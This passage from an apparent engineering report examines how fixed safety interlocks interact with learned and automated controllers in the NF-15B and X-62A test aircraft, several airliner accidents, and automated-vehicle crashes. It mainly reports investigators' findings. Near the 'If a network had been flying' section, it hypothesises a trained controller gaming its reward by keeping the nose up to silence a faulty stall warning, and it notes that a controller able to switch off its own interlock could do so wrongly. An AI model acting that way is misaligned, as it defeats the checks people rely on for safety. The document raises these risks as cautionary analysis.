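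With a frozen stabilator, the network often improved the pitch response but could introduce a rolling oscillation. The ratings below come from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Two pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), to rate how well they could hold a precise position in formation.

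| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight that had grown large and another that had stayed too small. In their model of the aircraft, raising the smaller weight restored a normal roll response. The network failed to raise that weight because it had a dead zone, a fixed rule that makes it ignore small errors so that it doesn't adapt constantly. The engineers had set the dead zones 20 per cent above the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. In flight, the roll errors stayed below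 that threshold even while the aircraft oscillated.

A dead zone limits learning rather than commands, so it is not strictly an interlock. But it shows how a sensible fixed rule can prevent a learned controller from correcting a problem that the controller caused. Smaller dead zones would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive. NASA changed the design for later flights. Burken, Hanson and colleagues reported on that follow-on work in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, where they wrote that the earlier system had brought little or no improvement after control-surface failures.

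### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the US Air Force has long used it to test experimental controls. In December 2022, agents (controllers trained by reinforcement learning) flew it. Edwards AFB's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights between the 1st and 16th of that month. According to SpaceWar, the agents came from four teams working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

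The aircraft's interlock is a set of "safety trips". The Air Current reports that the interlock monitors over 200 limits and that its core has not changed since the late 1990s, although the Air Force upgraded the computers around it in 2022 so that the aircraft could run learned models. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed test flight, explains that a trip switches off the experimental controls and returns the aircraft to flying like an ordinary F-16. Experiments must also stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

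This arrangement avoids most of the conflicts that a safety filter can cause. The trip ends the agent's control entirely, so the agent cannot counteract a correction, and a safety pilot takes over in whatever state the aircraft is in. However, a trip may also end a manoeuvre that was about to succeed. That is acceptable in an experiment, where the team can repeat the test, but an uncrewed aircraft would need something other than a safety pilot to take over.

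The trips also make development faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the team could change an agent in response to flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues. By the time of a later demonstration for the Secretary of the Air Force, the programme had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA*.

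Such figures cover how much the aircraft flew and how fast its software changed, but not how often a trip switched an agent off or what the agent was doing at the time. An official's statement that no safety issues arose does not show this either, because a trip that fires correctly may not count as an issue. To judge whether the interlock interfered with recoveries, outside researchers would need a record of each trip and the seconds before it.

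The question has become more relevant to this aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of missile-evasion software, again with test pilots aboard to disengage it. Evading a missile is a corrective action that may require hard turns, so it is likely to bring an aircraft closer to its limits than routine flying.

### How much a few trials can show

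Tests on real machines include things that programmers may have left out of a simulation, such as worn joints, late measurements and people who change how they fly. CoFiT reduced the time in violation for both of the humanoid's trackers, on the physical robot as well as in simulation. The time fell by 93 per cent in simulation and 83 per cent on the robot for TWIST2, and by 45 per cent in simulation and 31 per cent on the robot for SONIC. The scenes also differed, so these figures don't measure the simulator's error, but they show that the benefit was not merely a product of the simulator.

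In the F-15 flights, the engineers had an accurate model of the aircraft but did not foresee how the pilots would adapt. When Larson and colleagues fed a pilot's recorded stick movements into their simulator, the simulated aircraft moved almost exactly as the real one had. The engineers had expected a frozen stabilator to make the aircraft much harder to fly, but after some practice the pilots hardly minded it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that during the formation task the pilot was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, which changed how pitch and roll affected each other and may have influenced what the network learned.

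The samples are very small. In the humanoid test, five of the twenty TWIST2 trials needed a stop, all of them baseline trials. If the training had made no difference, all five stops would fall in the baseline group only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the effect is probably real. Its size is much less certain. A robot that failed a quarter of its attempts would still complete ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and a failure rate close to a quarter would be intolerable in a home or a warehouse. All the trials also repeated the same motion past a single ball.

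The F-15 ratings come from two pilots who often disagreed. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position and the network off, pilot A's rating for precise flying improved from 5 to 3 between two dates, apparently through practice. The network never improved his rating for that task by more than one point. Comparing only his earlier flights without the network to his later flights with it would have made the network look very effective.

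Safety precautions also keep the most dangerous recoveries out of the data. NASA's engineers did not try larger stabilator failures, because a sudden return to the conventional controls would have jolted the aircraft too violently. With few exceptions, they also ruled out tests in which a simulated hardover loaded the airframe beyond 80 per cent of its design limit. The humanoid's operators stopped it when it began to thrash, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered or fallen. For full-sized machines with people aboard, most records of recoveries that go badly wrong come from accidents.

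## Air accidents in which a protection system surprised the pilots

In several airliner accidents, investigators found from flight recorder data that fixed protection logic had overridden or warned a pilot who was trying to correct a problem. None of these aircraft had a learned controller.

In each case the logic depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. Raising the nose usually increases it. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

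### A weakened flare over the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Weehawken, New Jersey* (2010).

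Just before touchdown, a pilot flares by raising the nose to slow the descent. The A320's computers keep the angle of attack below the stall, much as a safety filter would, and near the limit they can weaken the pilot's nose-up commands. In the full accident report, NTSB (2010) found that this protection was active for the last 150 feet. The captain kept pulling his stick further back below 100 feet and had it against the stop in the last 50. The computers weakened these commands, and the aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees. The maximum for its weight and configuration was 17.5 degrees, so the aircraft did not use about 3.5 degrees of margin.

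*Airbus SAS A320-214*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The investigators, however, wrote that the aircraft still gave the maximum performance available at that moment, so it is unclear how much softer the landing could have been. They also attributed the difficulty of flaring partly to low airspeed. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall, although the captain believed he was flying faster.

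Another fixed rule may have kept him from noticing his low speed. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it. The investigators counted 15 such alerts between 300 feet and the water and concluded that these alerts had probably suppressed the low-speed warning. Arbitration between brake commands can use the same kind of fixed-priority rule, with the same weakness.

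The NTSB also credited the protection with letting the captain pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling. He had the protection only because he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, before reaching that step in the checklist. Otherwise the aircraft would have left "normal law", the control mode with the full set of protections. A pilot whose attention is narrowed by stress might pull too far in a low-speed glide. A stall at 50 feet would probably have been much worse than a flare with the nose a few degrees too low, so the protection seems to have been worth having.

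Airbus's training did not mention that the computers may weaken pilots' commands, and the investigators recommended telling pilots about this. Knowing it might not have made much difference in the accident. In simulator trials, even pilots who were expecting the engine failure met Airbus's targets for touchdown on water only once in 12 attempts.

### A pitch-down that the pilot could not stop

On 7 October 2008, the computers of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet, responded to a stall that was not happening. The protection system in the Hudson ditching had at least been using accurate flight data.

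The aircraft had three units measuring its motion and the air around it, and one began to send brief false values, or spikes. The computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, describes this method as very effective, except that it could not handle a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired.

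Two minutes after the fault began, the computers pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain, who was flying by hand, pulled back at once. For about two seconds his stick had no effect, and the aircraft dropped about 150 feet. The aircraft then responded normally, and he levelled off after losing 690 feet in all. The first pitch-down threw almost everybody who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the computers pitched the nose down again, more gently, and the captain's stick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

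The captain was not recovering from anything when the first pitch-down began. The computers created the emergency and then briefly blocked his correction, so this accident illustrates the second half of the problem better than the first. It also shows that the effects of a short override can last much longer than the override itself, since the false command lasted less than two seconds but the recovery took over twenty.

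### A correction that reset the system it opposed

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to counter the effects of a similar false signal for much longer. When the angle of attack reads too high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the Indonesian investigators, quoted in Bellamy (2019), Boeing had raised the limit on this movement to 2.5 degrees during development.

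On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Mechanics had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the new one read 21 degrees wrong, according to Good Morning America. MCAS used only one sensor, so it had no second reading to compare with the faulty one.

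A pilot whose aircraft keeps pushing its nose down will naturally trim it back up, using a switch that moves the stabiliser electrically. According to the findings listed by AirInsight, this command also reset MCAS, so the system could act again if the sensor was still reading too high. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees each time, and the crew trims back 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch, the stabiliser will be 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds, although no single movement exceeded the limit.

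The figures in that example are invented, but repetition was central to the official explanation. Boeing had followed guidance from the US regulator that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes a passage in which the investigators blamed the assumptions about crew response together with the repeated activations. A limit on each activation does not limit the total if the pilots' correction restores the full allowance.

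Five months later a similar fault brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that the false reading began 10 seconds after the aircraft raised its nose for take-off. The engines stayed at take-off thrust. The crew found it harder and harder to oppose MCAS with the control column and the electric trim, and eventually could not.

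MCAS's dependence on one sensor had met all certification requirements. The Indonesian findings, as reported by World of Aviation, attribute this to mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond and an incomplete review of the multiple effects on the flight deck. In a separate assessment of the air data system, Boeing treated the loss of one angle-of-attack reading and a false reading as independent events, and judged the combination to be beyond "extremely improbable". But MCAS used only one sensor, so a single fault was enough to give it a false reading, according to the findings that AirInsight lists. Boeing had also classed an unintended stabiliser movement as "Major", which according to Bellamy prevented further analysis of how it might happen.

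### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The computers had switched off the stall protection, so no protection overrode the pilots, but the remaining stall warning probably helped mislead them.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), gives the time of each event to the second. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers changed from normal law to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but no protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it continued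 for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs.

The stall warning then stopped, although the stall had deepened. The angle of attack was now over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The computers discard the angle-of-attack readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Without a valid angle there can be no stall warning. The rule is a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but it removed the warning when the aircraft was furthest outside normal flight.

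About half a minute later the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction. The angle of attack fell, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the warning by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. Anyone using the warning as a guide would therefore be led to raise the nose, which was the wrong action.

According to BEA, it was doubtless already too late to recover by the time the signal reversed. The crew had earlier heard a correct warning for almost a minute without identifying the stall, so the reversal cannot explain how the aircraft became unrecoverable. BEA gave the reversal more weight in explaining why the captain, who returned to the cockpit just as the warning stopped, could not work out what was wrong.

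The crew did not believe the first warning. It had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable. The flight director, a pair of guide bars on the main display, kept vanishing and reappearing and may have shown a command to raise the nose. The pilot flying may also have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. The explanation that bears directly on interlocks is that he may not have realised what the change to alternate law meant, and may have shared the common belief that this aircraft could not stall. That belief is correct in normal law, even with the stick held fully back.

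The simulated spacecraft that relied on the interlock to control its speed was similarly ill-prepared to fly without it. The A330 also gave little physical sign of the change. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull increasingly hard as the aircraft slows towards a stall. In alternate law, the A330 would eventually stall without any stick movement if the thrust was too low to maintain its speed.

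### Surprise as a fault in the partnership

Researchers had studied pilots' difficulties with cockpit automation for years before these accidents. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) drew on operational experience with the Airbus A320. They counted both unexpected actions and failures to act as expected as automation surprises. The pitch-downs on Qantas flight 72 are an example of the first kind, and a flare weaker than the pilot's command is an example of the second.

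Sarter and Woods trace surprises to a lack of mode awareness, meaning that the pilot does not know what the automation is doing or will do next. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they studied the question in full-mission simulation, where crews fly a whole flight instead of an isolated exercise. In both this paper and an earlier one, they reject the idea that the pilot alone is at fault, and in the earlier one they describe surprises as symptoms of a mismatch between the properties of people and machines.

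The accident investigations largely support this research. The crews lacked information that somebody else had. Airbus had not taught pilots that their commands might be weakened. The manuals and training for the 737 MAX contained no guidance on MCAS, according to World of Aviation's report on the Indonesian findings. On Air France flight 447, the display had lost its marks for the limiting speeds, so nothing visible confirmed the spoken warning. However, the research covers cockpit automation in general, most of which has nothing to do with emergencies. It explains how a protection system can surprise a crew but does not measure how often this happens.

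### The flights that leave no accident report

Accident investigators study protection systems mainly when something has gone wrong. If the A330's computers stop a careless pilot from stalling, the flight lands safely and there may be no public record of it. A collection of accident reports will therefore make protection look more dangerous than it is, even if every report is accurate.

The ATSB knew of only one case in over 28 million flight hours in which the A330 and A340's method of handling angle-of-attack data had led to a pitch-down. That is about 36 events per billion hours, well above the one per billion for an "extremely improbable" failure. The rate was still acceptable under the certification rules because the investigators judged the effect "hazardous", not "catastrophic". A rate based on one event is very rough, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.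 It also counts only the harm the protection did, not the stalls that the same computers prevented.

The BEA found that in earlier incidents with unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude, other crews had also doubted the stall warning or failed to react as expected. The warnings were brief, and flight safety was not at risk as long as the crews kept thrust, speed and attitude steady. Distrust of the warning was thus fairly common and usually harmless. Someone who studied only flight 447 could wrongly conclude that such distrust was enough to cause a crash.

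The clearest example of a protection system succeeding is the F-16 that Auto GCAS pulled out of a dive in May 2016. At the rate it had been falling, the aircraft would have hit the ground less than nine seconds later. The pilot was unconscious, so neither a warning nor a system that waited for his consent could have helped him.

An unconscious pilot does not oppose a protection system's inputs, so flight 1549 is better evidence of how a pilot and a protection system share the controls. The pilot was trying to touch down slowly without stalling, and the system's inputs were meant to produce the same result, but they both helped and hindered him within the same few seconds.

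### If a network had been flying

Comparing these crews with learned controllers requires inference. The comparison starts from what the pilots did well, including some things that a network with fixed weights generally cannot do.

The captain of Qantas flight 72 noticed that his speed and altitude readings were fluctuating and saw no sign that the aircraft was really near a stall. He stopped trusting his own display and flew by the standby instruments and his colleague's. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the one that crashed, a different crew had the same MCAS problem, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and used the manual wheel for the rest of the flight. Both crews formed a new idea of what was wrong and acted on it within minutes. A network can compare three sensors if engineers give it all three and train it on disagreements between them, but it is unlikely to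 work out in flight that a system absent from its training is moving the tail.

People do not reliably recognize what is happening in an emergency. The crew of Air France flight 447 had time, working engines and a correct stall warning that lasted 54 seconds, but they never identified the stall. According to BEA, the pilots were startled and their cooperation broke down. In another accident, NTSB found that stress had narrowed the captain's attention, although he otherwise handled the emergency very well. A neural network has no equivalent of stress, but unfamiliar inputs can make its output just as poor.

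A network could have a large advantage over pilots in how much it can practise. The two copilots of flight 447 had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Engineers could train a network on thousands of such failures, with every protection switching on and off at awkward moments. Training with the filter on reduced violations for both of the humanoid's trackers, so we can reasonably expect some benefit here too.

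The benefit would be limited to failures that somebody had thought to simulate. Airbus missed the problem with spikes 1.2 seconds apart in its peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992, and the manufacturer of the faulty unit had never identified that kind of failure. A training programme based on the same analyses would probably have omitted the problem too. Simulating a stall like flight 447's would also require a good model of an airliner at a 40-degree angle of attack, far outside normal flight.

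Training could make the reversed stall warning more dangerous. Suppose engineers teach a network to avoid stalls by deducting reward for every second that the warning sounds. Below 60 knots, pulling the nose up keeps the warning silent and lowering the nose brings it back. This might mislead a pilot once or twice in a few minutes, but a network could go through it thousands of times in training and learn to keep the nose up, unless the reward also penalised the resulting fall heavily enough. Engineers could prevent this by basing the reward on the simulator's true angle of attack, but only if they knew that the warning was faulty at low speed.

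The hardest difference to remove between pilots and a learned controller is that pilots can switch off the protection system. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight kept control because they could stop the system that was pushing the nose down. Engineers could let a controller switch off its interlock too, but it could then do so when the interlock is acting correctly.

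## Crashes and incidents involving automated vehicles

In 2018, Uber's test cars switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, a working interlock, whenever Uber's driving software took control. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A fixed rule in Uber's software had also held back braking for one second during the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

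Crashes like this one are more relevant here than the air accidents because software was driving, but the official documents don't specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. They show how fixed rules can obstruct an automated driver, but not whether training made the obstruction worse.

### Two braking systems without an arbitration rule

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving system. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking worked when a person drove but switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons why Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems commanded braking.

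Switching off one system can be a sound solution if the remaining system does everything the other one did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its capabilities.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

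These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Its system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the real car was travelling slightly faster. The simulation also ran Volvo's system alone, so it doesn't show what would have happened if both systems had braked, or if Uber's software had steered while Volvo's system braked.

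### A rule that held back emergency braking

Uber's software could brake by itself, but only within limits. It counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. The jerk limit controlled how quickly the braking could build up.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, could take over during that second but received no alert that it had begun. If the car could still avoid the collision within the limits afterwards, the software braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

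Action suppression was itself an interlock. It triggered when the car needed an emergency manoeuvre, so it interrupted a corrective action every time, whereas most interlocks do so only sometimes, as a side effect.

The table follows the car's own data, as NTSB published them.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
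| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph | The classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
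| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the software |

Just before the impact, the car was slowing slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction and was not yet braking for the woman.

The software had already failed to predict the woman's path when action suppression began. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later ran the crash data through a newer version of its software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, but it suggests that a car with better prediction would not have triggered the emergency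 rule.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the emergency rule left her one second to act, so it could work only if she was already watching. She looked back at the road about one second before impact, when suppression had already begun, and touched the steering wheel too late to affect the outcome.

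### What immediate braking would have changed

The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate how much the suppression mattered, although NTSB did not publish such an estimate. They imply that the car covered about 22.3 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. It was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph) when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed v at the point of impact would have been given by

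v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3,

which makes v about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and somebody walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 60 centimetres in that time. The woman might therefore have been nearer the edge of the car or just clear of it.

However, Uber limited jerk to 5 m/s³, so the deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. The next table applies the same calculation to different limits, assuming braking starts when the software recognised the emergency.

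| Braking | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded, with suppression | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 30 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Car stops about 1.6 metres short |

The lower figure in each range includes the slight deceleration for the turn, and the higher figure excludes it. The last row uses the Tempe police's estimate that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Real brakes take time to respond, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6 metres.

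By this estimate, removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only 4 to 9 mph. The jerk limit would still have prevented most of the remaining reduction. A reviewer who examined only the delay could have removed it and left the car almost as dangerous.

Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. That concern had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of those another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. NTSB's documents do not give the number that followed sudden braking. But the software could have braked gently during the one-second check. At 3 m/s² during the check and 7 m/s² afterwards, the car would have hit the woman at about 32 mph, and a false alarm would have caused only a brisk slowdown.

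Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a different design. The software no longer suppressed its response to an emergency, and it braked to reduce the severity of a crash even if it could not prevent one. Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, moved its radars to another frequency, and kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on. It also worked with Volvo to decide which system has priority when both command braking. That depends on the circumstances, but NTSB does not give the rule.

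Within nine months of the crash, the two companies had solved both problems that had made the systems incompatible. Uber reported that false emergency braking had not increased. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph, initially on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy 45 mph road.

### A post-crash rule that moved the car again

A rule delayed a corrective action in the Tempe crash, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a rule undid one that the car had already completed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM). According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car moved to the right and braked aggressively but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath.

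Cruise had designed its software to reduce further risk after a collision. The collision detection subsystem detected impacts and chose a response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The subsystem classified this frontal impact as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over.

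Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to investigate the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes how she then dropped out of view of the lidar, the car's laser distance sensor. The car dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. Because of an error in its estimated position, the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved little even after a real side impact.

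Cruise's filing describes aggressive braking, but Fox Business, citing Exponent's analysis, reports that the car slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before it hit her. Both accounts may be accurate if the car braked hard but too late to lose much speed.

The rule failed much as the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 did when they acted on a false stall reading. Both responses would have been reasonable if the information had been correct. The pull-over also shows a weakness particular to rules that act after an emergency. A person who has just been hit is likely to be where the sensors cannot detect her, so an apparently clear road is poor evidence that the car can safely move. A rule could require positive evidence that nobody is under the car, or a decision by a remote employee, before it releases the brakes.

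A driverless car that follows a rule to stay put after every minor bump may block traffic or an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive reported that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was already investigating Cruise for cars that became immobile on the road and for unexpected braking. Pulling over by default was therefore an understandable choice for many collisions, but the software had to recognize the exceptions, and a single wrong classification was enough to make it fail.

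Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software to update the collision detection subsystem. The company stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in this crash, but did not explain in its filing how the logic changed. Before the recall, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's safety research covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have between 2 and 22 such collisions over that distance. Road testing is unlikely to reveal a fault this rare before the cars carry passengers.

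NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation in January 2025. The regulator had analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts led to a collision, and three caused injuries. In all five collisions, the car had taken avoiding action first. Designers of a rule that chooses what to do after a collision should therefore expect that it will usually take over from a corrective action, while the car is braking or swerving. Cruise had ceased operating by then, so little evidence from public roads shows how well the update worked.

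Cruise did not state in its filing whether engineers wrote the collision classifier as rules or trained it. If they trained it, the fixed rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over would have acted directly on the classifier's error, whereas fixed rules usually guard against the errors of learned components.

### Test drivers injured by hard braking

A car can also injure people without hitting anything. In late August 2026, TechCrunch reported injuries to test drivers in cars run by Waymo and Zoox, the driverless-taxi companies owned by Alphabet and Amazon. Its figures came from data supplied to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. Other outlets repeated the findings in September.

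BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, caused largely by aggressive braking. In Phoenix, a car braked without explanation and the injured driver was off work for over five months. Cars also braked hard for no clear reason in two or more of the other cases. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist.

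The totals vary slightly between accounts. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports more than 20 injuries. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) reports 16 injuries at Waymo's contractors and up to 8 at Zoox over 2024 and 2025, and says collisions did not cause them. The accounts agree on the main pattern, but they all rely on TechCrunch's reading of the same data, so they do not confirm one another.

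Some of the Zoox injuries happened during what the company calls a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole driving system and the car stops suddenly in traffic. The X-62A's safety trips, by contrast, leave the aircraft flying under a pilot's control.

How hard the car brakes in such a stop can matter as much as whether it stops. Suppose a car at 20 m/s shuts down and brakes at 8 m/s², and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 8 m/s². The first car stops in 25 metres, but the second needs 55, so it hits the first at about 12 m/s. If the first car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it stops in 40 metres and the second stops about 5 metres behind it. Gentler braking would also put less strain on the test driver's neck. Harder braking is better only if there is something in front of the car, and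 a shutdown caused by an internal fault does not mean that there is.

The published accounts do not describe what the driving software was doing when a nogo event began. If the car was driving straight along a clear road, the shutdown caused an unnecessary stop but did not interrupt a recovery. If it was swerving or changing lanes, the shutdown may have taken away steering control or tyre grip that the manoeuvre needed. The injuries show that sudden stops can hurt people, but it is only plausible that a shutdown conflicted with a corrective action.

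Waymo put the injuries in the context of the tens of millions of miles its cars had covered with human operators. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with millions of miles of testing. Neither company said in its reply how many hard stops were unnecessary, and test drivers' injury reports would not count the stops that hurt nobody.

### Sudden braking without a known cause

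Several safety recalls and investigations have involved braking that could have come from an interlock. The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024, after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. According to 凤凰网, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA later closed the investigation after accepting that a software update had fixed the problem.

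In August 2024, Cruise recalled the driving software in its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles because of a related fault. The cars might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), states that this increases the risk of a crash. Braking in this situation worsens the danger that triggers it, because slowing down brings the vehicle behind closer. The notice's summary does not specify whether the brake command came from a fixed rule, a learned part of the software or a disagreement between the two.

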